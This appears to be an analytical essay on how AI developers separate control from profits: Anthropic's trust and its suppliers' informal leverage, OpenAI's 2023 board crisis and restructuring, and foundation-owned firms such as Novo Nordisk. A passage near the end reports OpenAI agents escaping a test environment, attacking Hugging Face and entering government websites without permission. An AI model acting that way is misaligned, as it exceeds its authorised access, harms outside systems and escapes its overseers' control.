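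The sale also took place in a boom. Investors who wanted to own part of a leading AI developer had few to choose from, since OpenAI had not listed, and they may have expected such fast growth that they did not worry about governance. Adams and Ferreira report that SpaceX had raised more than $85 billion in June, although Elon Musk controlled more than 80 percent of its votes. Musk also owned about 42 percent of the cash-flow rights, so those buyers relied on a founder who would lose a fortune if the company did badly. Anthropic's buyers accepted trustees who would lose nothing, but they had never seen those trustees block a profitable product. We can't tell from the price whether buyers valued the trust or assumed it would never do anything expensive. A second sale, after the trustees had cost shareholders a significant amount of money, would be much better evidence.

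### Influence through money and chips

Investors who hold nonvoting shares give up one way of influencing a company. Weiss argues that formal powers such as board seats and vetoes only partly determine who controls a startup, because anyone who supplies essential money, computing power or knowledge can also influence it through informal control. This can work even on guardians who care only about the public, since they may give way if they think the company would otherwise fail and leave the public worse off. OpenAI's board came under this kind of pressure from staff and Microsoft in 2023.

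Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are in a good position to exert it. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the sale and Google 13.4 percent, before a small reduction from the last shares sold. Both hold nonvoting shares and both sell Anthropic computing power. Nolan (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia committed $5 billion and $10 billion to the company in late 2025. Several suppliers have promised more money or capacity on conditions:

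| Supplier | What it still offers | Conditions and exits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $10 billion in financing | Revenue targets and terms in other computing contracts; Google can defer the part tied to revenue |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion in share purchases | Delivery and use of AMD's chips |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in loans that replace rent on equipment | 9 percent interest, or 13 percent on loans issued while a breach lasts |
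| SpaceXAI | Computing capacity worth up to $120.5 billion | From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice |

These terms come from Anthropic's filings, as described by Rijo and by Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. None of the conditions they describe concerns a model's release or the values it follows. Most reward Anthropic for installing more chips. Google's revenue targets come closest to affecting releases, because holding back a product reduces revenue.

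Anthropic also owes large sums whether or not it uses the capacity it has ordered. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and just under $45 billion to Microsoft, over periods ending between 2033 and 2036. Zinner explains that Anthropic can leave these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

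Fixed bills put pressure on a board even if no supplier complains. Anthropic has to pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from September 30, 2026, or $5.9 billion a month, while its revenue in the third quarter averaged $5.6 billion a month. If the directors delayed a major model by six months, about $35 billion in bills would come due during the delay. Waiting would cost a software company with few fixed costs much less.

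For now, Anthropic can go some time without new investment. Mowshowitz calculates that it had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale. The total, roughly $248 billion, would cover more than three years of bills at the current rate even without any revenue. If Google withheld its remaining $10 billion, Anthropic would lose an amount equal to about 4 percent of that total. An investor's threat to withhold money is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, and the listing has weakened it further.

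Chips are harder to replace than money. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing power than the roughly $800 billion it had committed to buy by October. Anthropic has spread its orders, with agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, but it still describes Amazon's cloud business as its primary cloud provider and training partner. A company can borrow from a different bank within weeks, but moving a large model's training to another supplier's chips may take much longer, and that supplier may have none to spare.

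### How a supplier could press a board it cannot elect

Imagine an AI company whose independent directors decide to hold back a finished model for six months of safety tests. One of its suppliers owns nonvoting shares, has promised it more financing and would prefer an earlier release. The pressure could build as follows:

1. The delay reduces sales, and the company's revenue over the past twelve months falls below a target in the financing agreement.
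2. The agreement lets the supplier defer its next payment, so it does, without needing the board's consent.
3. The company asks for extra chips to train its next model. The supplier has promised only the capacity already under contract and can offer the extra chips to a rival.
4. In a routine meeting, the supplier tells the company's executives that it could probably find more chips if the release went ahead on time.
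5. The executives warn the directors that the delay now threatens the next model as well as this one.
6. The directors decide that a weakened company would do less for safety than a slightly hasty one. They approve the release, and the minutes record an ordinary business decision.

The supplier never votes and breaks no contract. The directors may even be right to change their minds, which makes this kind of influence hard to condemn or forbid. It is also hard for trustees to notice, because they wouldn't understand why their directors had changed their minds unless they knew about the meeting in step 4.

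Steps 1 and 2 rest on terms like those Google has. The later steps are conjecture, and there are good reasons a real supplier might hold back. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth close to $190 billion at the listing price, so a quarrel that reduced the company's value by 5 percent would cost Google more than $9 billion. Google and Amazon also each expect to collect over $100 billion from their contracts. Suppliers' interests differ, too. Google sells its own AI models and might welcome a six-month delay to a competitor's release.

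SpaceXAI's right to cancel gives it stronger influence, because it covers capacity that Anthropic already uses and not just chips it hopes to get. Once all that capacity is running, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for it, more than half its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. From spring 2027, SpaceXAI could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. It did not buy shares in November's private sale, and it would not need any to threaten cancellation. A longer notice period or spare capacity elsewhere would limit this influence more than rules about which investors may vote, which have no effect on a supplier in this position.

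Zinner stresses that the contracts do not show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic, and no public record shows one doing so. This is only mildly reassuring, since a successful hint would leave no record. But the lack of a record is also a problem for critics who treat every supply contract as a form of control, because their claim would look equally true if the suppliers had never mentioned safety.

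### What would settle the question

There are too few AI developers to measure well how control affects the price investors pay for shares. The ideal evidence would compare the cost of capital, which is the return investors demand before they invest, at similar developers under different kinds of control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was recently seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than Anthropic's, but the two companies differ in growth, products and costs as well as in who chooses their directors.

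Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, their price could help show how investors value the trust's powers. If the trust gained or lost a power, the price should move by as much as investors think the change affects the value of their shares. But the price also moves for other reasons. If those typically move it by 3 percent a day, and news about the trust changes the company's value by 1 percent, or about $14 billion, researchers would need around 70 such announcements to have a good chance of detecting the effect. They would have a better chance with one dramatic event, such as the trustees replacing several directors to stop a release.

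Informal control is hard to assess, more for lack of documents than for lack of statistics. Anthropic published many of its supply and financing contracts in October, but Rijo found that it had blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity milestones tied to Amazon's, and the prices of the chips. American rules allow this for terms that a company considers confidential and not material to investors. Without the targets, outsiders can't work out whether a six-month delay would trigger Google's right to defer payment. Anthropic says it has met the targets in the past, but doesn't say by how much.

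Other companies' filings fill few of the gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed that year. It counted 18 ties between Anthropic and these companies, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus did not mention the internet company Akamai, although Akamai's filings show that Anthropic has committed to pay it about $11.6 billion.

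Anthropic could answer the most important questions without revealing its prices. It could say how far its revenue would have to fall before any supplier could withhold money, and whether any supplier has ever deferred a payment or objected to a delay. Its decision this autumn to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks would be a good first case, because the suppliers whose chips it would have used must have learned of the change. The trustees could report on this in their yearly commentary if Anthropic tells them when a supplier complains.

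## Did the separation hold at OpenAI?

From 2019, OpenAI's investors had claims on its profits, while a nonprofit board that they did not elect had full formal control. No other AI company has tried this for as long. The board used its greatest power once, in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it had to reinstate him within days. Two years later, OpenAI changed the arrangement, removing the limits on investors' returns but leaving the nonprofit with the right to choose the company's directors.

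### What the nonprofit controlled

The nonprofit owned the entity that managed the for-profit partnership, so its directors could dismiss the chief executive, stop a product or refuse a deal. They chose their own successors, and most of them had to be independent, which meant holding no stake in OpenAI. They also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before then. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board and no vote.

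The board began 2023 with nine members. Three left that year and the others did not replace them, so six people held all this power by the autumn. Two of the six were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

### Four days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman. They were Toner, McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Their public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the decision only just before the public did.

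Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. Late on Sunday, the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who by then regretted taking part in the dismissal.

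The board gave in late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the board added Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft soon received a nonvoting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back immediately, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out and reported in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about product safety or finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board.

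### Why the legal power failed

The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. If everyone who signed the letter had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with about 70 employees.

Many of those employees owned a stake in OpenAI and expected to sell some of it soon, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Some may have signed out of loyalty, but a safety-minded employee who privately agreed with the board would have had to give up a large sum to say so.

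Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. It could pay 700 researchers and supply the computing power they needed, and its licence to OpenAI's existing models meant they would not have to start again from nothing. Employees who own shares rarely overturn a board's decision, because they rarely have another employer ready to hire all of them within days. Microsoft got the outcome it wanted without casting a vote, which is a clear example of informal control.

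The board's silence weakened its position. In November 2023, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors whom most of them had never met and who had given only a one-sentence explanation. Six months later, Toner gave some details, saying that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. A fuller explanation at the time might not have moved employees who had a fortune at stake, but it would have given the undecided a reason to wait and made Microsoft's offer look less like a rescue.

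One case cannot show which of these weaknesses mattered most, but a board could fix some more easily than others. Directors can easily prepare a successor and a public explanation before they act. It is much harder to run an AI company without depending on a large supplier of computing power, or to hire talented researchers without offering them shares.

### A plan to buy out the nonprofit

Investors then used their contracts to press OpenAI to restructure, so keeping the old limits could cost it many billions of dollars. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. The Japanese technology group SoftBank, which led the next funding round, could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

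OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would run the business. The nonprofit would have received a large shareholding and spent the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health care and education. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. This would have reversed the separation of profits from control, because the nonprofit, which represented the public, would have received a share of the profits but given up its control over decisions.

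In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who by then ran a rival developer, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, but the offer made it harder to argue that those assets were worth much less.

Opponents appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general on April 9, 2025. Later that month, former OpenAI employees and academics sent both attorneys general an open letter titled "Not For Private Gain", which asked them to stop the plan because it would remove the safeguards the nonprofit was meant to provide. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Oliver Hart, who had helped develop the theory of amoral drift. A fair price for the nonprofit's shares would not have met their objection, because money could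 not replace the power to stop a dangerous release.

These two officials could act because OpenAI was a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. The 2023 rules of Anthropic's trust gave people outside the company no such representative.

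Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its first plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI said it made the decision after talking to both.

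OpenAI disputed its critics' case. In the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the April 9 petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the organisation's charitable focus.

### Who owns OpenAI, and what went with the cap

The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

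Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares with no limit on returns. Whether this was a good trade for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps totaled $1 trillion, an invented figure, and the nonprofit received nothing until investors and employees had reached them. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, but its new 26 percent share would give it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules, compared with $1.3 trillion from the new share. The nonprofit would receive the same amount either way if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion.

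The Foundation therefore does better if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and far worse if OpenAI earns the enormous sums the cap was meant for. Its right to extra shares narrows the gap in the best outcomes, but future share sales will shrink its 26 percent stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by five critics from the coalition behind the open letter, values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion and welcomes the chance to start spending it sooner.

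Investors had agreed to the caps when they bought their claims, so the old terms already entitled them to everything OpenAI had promised. Removing the caps gave them a right to profits above those limits, which they had not originally paid for. The nonprofit received a large fixed stake in return, and California accepted the exchange on the condition that it was financially fair to the nonprofit.

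The stake also gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company's value, which Anthropic's trustees lack. If the Foundation's directors delay a model and the company loses $4 billion in value, the Foundation loses about $1 billion that it could have given away. Investors may find this shared interest reassuring, but it also gives a director who wants to fund medical research a legitimate reason to prefer an early release.

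### What the Foundation can decide

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the Foundation's powers, most of which come from a special class of shares called Class N. These shares let the Foundation choose the whole board, unlike Anthropic's Class N shares, which have no votes.

| Decision | What the Foundation can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | Appoint all of them and remove any of them | Most of the Foundation's own directors sit on the company's board |
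| Releasing a model | Require safeguards or halt the release, through its safety committee | The committee depends on the company for information |
| Setting a model's values | Nothing specific, unless the values affect safety or security | OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security" |
| Selling the company or changing its mission | Refuse written approval | The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares |

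The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The old nonprofit board could in principle have done the same, but only by overruling or replacing the chief executive. A narrow veto may be easier to use, because seven hundred employees are unlikely to resign over a month's delay to one model.

The memorandum also changes the directors' duties. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the one Anthropic's directors follow. On every other subject, OpenAI's directors may strike the usual balance, so the rule's effect depends largely on which decisions count as safety decisions. The choice to enter a military contract, for example, could be classified either way.

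The nonprofit's board can no longer decide alone whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Under the new agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts has to verify any such claim. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI can now spread its orders among suppliers, as Anthropic does, so a single partner has less power over it than Microsoft had in 2023.

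The attorneys general also kept a role. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. The memorandum doesn't let California Attorney General Rob Bonta veto such a change, though he could challenge it in court. It also doesn't stop the Foundation's directors from deciding later that the mission no longer requires their control.

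### Two boards with mostly the same people

When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee. He may attend all the company's board meetings, and the company must give him the same papers as its directors.

The overlap means the Foundation's directors mostly appoint and supervise themselves. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. The nonprofit board's attempt to impose its judgment in November 2023 is a counterexample, but all the directors who tried, except D'Angelo, had left the board within the week.

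Both attorneys general required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, finds that only 2 of the Foundation's 11 directors serve solely on its board, so the other nine can outvote them whenever the two bodies' interests conflict.

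Some of the nine have other ties to the business. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI also signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. These ties do not prove that anyone put private interests first. Directors of the old nonprofit could also have such ties, because the independence rule covered only stakes in OpenAI itself. The memorandum sets a stricter standard, but it lets the company's board decide which of its members are independent.

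The mission-only rule gives directors on both boards the same duty when they discuss safety, which removes some of the conflict. It does not help when the Foundation has to decide, for instance, whether the company is paying for enough staff to support the Foundation's oversight.

Christiano has technical knowledge that Anthropic's present trustees lack, and is unusually pessimistic about AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years at 15 percent, and judged that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify, but they can verify little of either for the safety committee.

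### The committee's record

The committee began in May 2024 with four directors, including Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive helped to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent under Kolter.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the committee oversees those decisions. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final say on releases.

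The best evidence of how the committee uses that power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He reported no resistance. This is stronger evidence than anything known about Anthropic's trustees, because it shows a body that investors did not elect slowing commercial releases. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long. A week's delay would cost the company little, and the lack of resistance may mean only that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

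In July 2026, OpenAI models that had left a test environment broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but said there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and the company took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

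A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because nobody had released the models. The committee's mandate also covers development, so it could have ordered the tests to stop if it had known about the warning signs. It is unknown whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This testimony is hard to reconcile with the powers in the memorandum.

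OpenAI then slowed down several times. In August, it paused some training and testing, citing the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, had dangerous hacking skills (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). In September, it stopped training its most advanced models after agents entered government websites without permission. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and it lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On September 28, the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

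No public source shows that the Foundation's committee had a part in either pause or in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee may have pressed for all three decisions in private. Managers may equally have acted first, knowing that the committee would refuse, or for other reasons, such as the public alarm over the attack. The nonprofit would deserve credit only under the first two explanations.

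### Prosecutors, a donor and a stock listing

Bonta had negotiated the Foundation's powers, but he acted himself rather than leave the matter to the Foundation. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16.

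*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. A state could bring these claims against any company, so the case does not depend on the Foundation's powers. If Bonta wins, shareholders will lose money because of decisions that most of them had no vote on, and the Foundation will bear about a quarter of the loss.

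Musk had sued to enforce OpenAI's original promises, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The restructuring stayed in place, and the case did not settle whether OpenAI had broken those promises. It also shows why a charity needs a permanent public supervisor, since a donor can miss a deadline or, like Musk, own a competitor.

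In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing. Not For Private Gain, which expects the listing in 2027 or sooner, wants the company to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contractual rights will survive it. The memorandum gives some protection, because OpenAI generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create shares that can vote for directors. Outsiders can't check whether the Class N shares and the committee's rights will survive until OpenAI publishes the papers.

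### Did officials save the nonprofit's control, or did its limits give way?

On one reading, the nonprofit kept control because public officials defended it. The first plan would have ended that control, two attorneys general objected, and the final plan kept it. OpenAI and the attorneys general agree on this explanation, which is unusually good evidence about why a company made a decision. On this reading, protecting a mission requires an enforcer who owns no shares and whom staff cannot pressure by threatening to quit.

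The other reading is that each limit gave way when keeping it put a lot of money at risk. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive failed when using it threatened the company's survival. OpenAI dropped the cap when investors made billions of dollars conditional on a new structure, and the board lost its sole right to declare AGI in the same round of deals. On this view, nobody has yet used the remaining powers with that much at stake.

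The first reading better explains why the Foundation still appoints the directors. SoftBank and the 2024 investors had asked for a restructuring, and OpenAI planned to respond by removing the nonprofit from control. It would probably have done so without Jennings and Bonta. The second reading better explains what the officials conceded. They could have insisted on a limit on investors' returns, but they accepted a shareholding for the Foundation instead.

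The profit cap, which disappeared, takes money from investors in every very successful future, and they can estimate the loss when they decide whether to invest. The veto over releases, which survived, takes nothing from them until someone uses it, and they may hope that nobody will. Investors therefore had good reason to fight the cap and tolerate the veto. If that is why the veto survived, its survival shows that investors had little to lose by accepting it, and is much weaker evidence that it would hold in a crisis.

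The protection also depends on who holds office. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a successor could let the 21-day notice period pass without acting. Employees still own shares and can still leave. A committee order to hold back a major model in the months before the listing would cost those employees, Microsoft and the Foundation money, and nobody has shown that any of the committee's known delays cost all three money.

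## How long the separation has lasted in foundation-owned and trust-owned companies

OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors have shared one company for seven years, and Anthropic's trust is three years old. Some companies have kept voting rights separate from rights to profits for far longer. Most of these, including Carlsberg, Rolex and Ikea, belong to foundations, which have no owners, according to Thomsen and Kavadis in *Enterprise Foundations*. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, estimates that foundation-owned companies make up about 70 percent of the value of the Danish stock market.

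A founder usually creates such a company by giving its shares to a foundation, and cannot take them back. The foundation's charter typically requires its board to preserve the business and to spend the dividends on research, education or other good causes. The board usually chooses its own new members, as Anthropic's trustees do. If these arrangements tended to collapse or ruin the companies, the outlook for trustees of AI companies would be poor.

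### Three ways to divide votes from equity

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the obesity drug Wegovy, has A shares with 100 votes each and B shares with 10, according to its *Ownership and share model*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings, and the foundation's articles forbid it to sell them. Anyone can buy B shares on the stock market. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* reports that the company holds 28.1 percent of the shares and 77.3 percent of the votes, a gap of about 49 percentage points.

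At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charity called the Robert Bosch Stiftung holds 94 percent of the capital. A separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, holds most of the votes and practically none of the capital. Bosch says this body's task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and financial independence. The Bosch family keeps 0.001 percent of the shares and around 7 percent of the votes, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020), so the Industrietreuhand can have at most about 93 percent of the votes.

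Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains the split as a way to keep charity separate from business. Thomsen suspects the motive was tax. The state of Baden-Württemberg, where Bosch is based, exempts a foundation from tax only if it stays out of the management of its company.

In 2022 the family that founded Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, transferred all the voting stock, about 2 percent of the shares, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 percent, nonvoting stock worth around $3 billion, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. Fortune (2022) reported that family members and their closest advisers would oversee the trust, which approves new directors and changes to the charter.

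| Company | Who holds most of the votes? | Who holds most of the equity? | Can outsiders invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | The Novo Nordisk Foundation (77.3%) | Other shareholders (71.9%) | Yes |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand (at most about 93%) | The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity (94%) | No |
| Patagonia | The Patagonia Purpose Trust (100%) | The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit (98%) | No |

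The charities that own most of Bosch and Patagonia received their shares as gifts, and neither company has to persuade them to invest. Novo Nordisk is a much closer parallel to an AI developer, because outside investors hold most of its equity and bought it knowing the Novo Nordisk Foundation could outvote them.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has published studies of these companies since the 1990s. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), the one most directly about durability, compared 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies had a closure rate of 1.5 percent, against 2.8 percent for the others, and survived longer. They also borrowed less, which helps a company get through bad years. Equity financed 52 percent of their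 assets, compared with 42 percent for the others.

Size explains some of this. The average foundation-owned company had 817 employees and the average comparison company had 38, and small companies close more often whoever owns them. The difference in closures remained when Thomsen and colleagues looked only at larger companies, but not when they compared foundations with family owners. Estimates of overall survival still favoured the foundations. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any committed owner, including a family.

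In a review of earlier research, Thomsen finds little sign of waste in large foundation-owned companies, although economists have reason to expect it when controllers cannot keep the profits. Between 2000 and 2012, large Danish foundation-owned companies earned a higher return on their assets than other large companies, while small ones earned a lower return than other small companies. Foundation-owned companies also had steadier earnings than other companies, and their sales grew more slowly, at 4.8 percent a year compared with 6.7 percent.

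The German evidence is less favourable. One study found a significantly lower return on shareholders' money in foundation-owned companies, perhaps because they employ more people and borrow less. In another, investors apparently preferred less foundation ownership, since share prices rose after 22 announcements that a foundation was reducing its stake. Prices did not fall significantly after 30 announcements of an increase.

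Thomsen found that foundations whose boards choose their own successors have performed no worse financially than those where outsiders appoint the board, and if anything slightly better. This is relevant to the complaint that trustees should not pick their own successors, but critics of Anthropic's trust also worry about whom the trustees answer to, which financial results don't measure.

All these figures could reflect which companies end up with foundations, since a founder is more likely to endow a foundation with a thriving business than with a failing one. Suppose half of all companies are strong and close at a rate of 1 percent, and the other half are weak and close at a rate of 4.6 percent, for an average of 2.8 percent. If six in seven foundation-owned companies were strong, the group's rate would be about 1.5 percent even if foundation ownership had no effect.

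The best evidence comes from companies that change owners. Kuhn and Thomsen compared companies that moved to foundation ownership with similar ones that did not, and found no significant difference in performance afterwards. Foundations probably do not make companies more profitable, but they do not appear to seriously harm them either. The Carlsberg Foundation, which itself controls a brewer, funds some of the research on such foundations, including the project described in its *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*.

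### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021 and became Europe's most valuable company. It then ran short of manufacturing capacity, underestimated cheaper copies of the drug in the United States, and lost its lead to its American rival Eli Lilly. By October 2025 its shares had fallen by about two-thirds from their 2024 peak. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, thought the company's board had reacted too slowly. He had already pressed the board to appoint a new chief executive faster. The new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, announced 9,000 job cuts.

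The board offered to add a few new members while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. On October 21 Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides had failed to agree and that chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors would leave. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) argued that the company needed new skills quickly in a fast-moving market. It nominated Sørensen to chair the board for two to three years while keeping his post at the foundation. Shareholders voted on November 14, and the foundation's votes decided the result.

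Other investors had mixed reactions. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that California's teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes. The head of the Danish Shareholders' Association told Reuters' Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the company should have an independent chair within 18 months. But a fund manager at Union Investment, a shareholder, said shareholders might accept the weaker governance for a while, given the old board's mistakes.

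The shareholders other than the foundation could not have changed the outcome, because they had less than 23 percent of the votes despite owning almost 72 percent of the company. They could sell their shares, and the share price fell by about 5 percent in the days after the announcement, although it is hard to separate the effect of the dispute from that of the company's other troubles.

Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) describes Sørensen's double role as a test of foundation ownership, which people normally associate with stability. The episode showed that votes without most of the equity can still work under pressure. The foundation replaced the leaders of the board in 24 days, while OpenAI's nonprofit failed to replace OpenAI's chief executive. The foundation had an easier task because it supported the chief executive and removed part-time directors, whom few employees would follow to a competitor.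 It also helped that a drug company keeps its patents and factories when people leave.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power to make Novo Nordisk compete harder, which is nearly the opposite of what Anthropic's trustees are for. Money may be part of the reason, since the foundation, like OpenAI's Foundation, has a charitable reason to want higher profits and Anthropic's trustees do not. The foundation's holding company, Novo Holdings, received about €2 billion in dividends in 2025 from Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis, and its income was lower because Novo Nordisk did not buy back shares that year (Novo Holdings 2026). BioSpace reports that Novo Holdings' total assets fell by 34 percent, mainly because of Novo Nordisk's share price.

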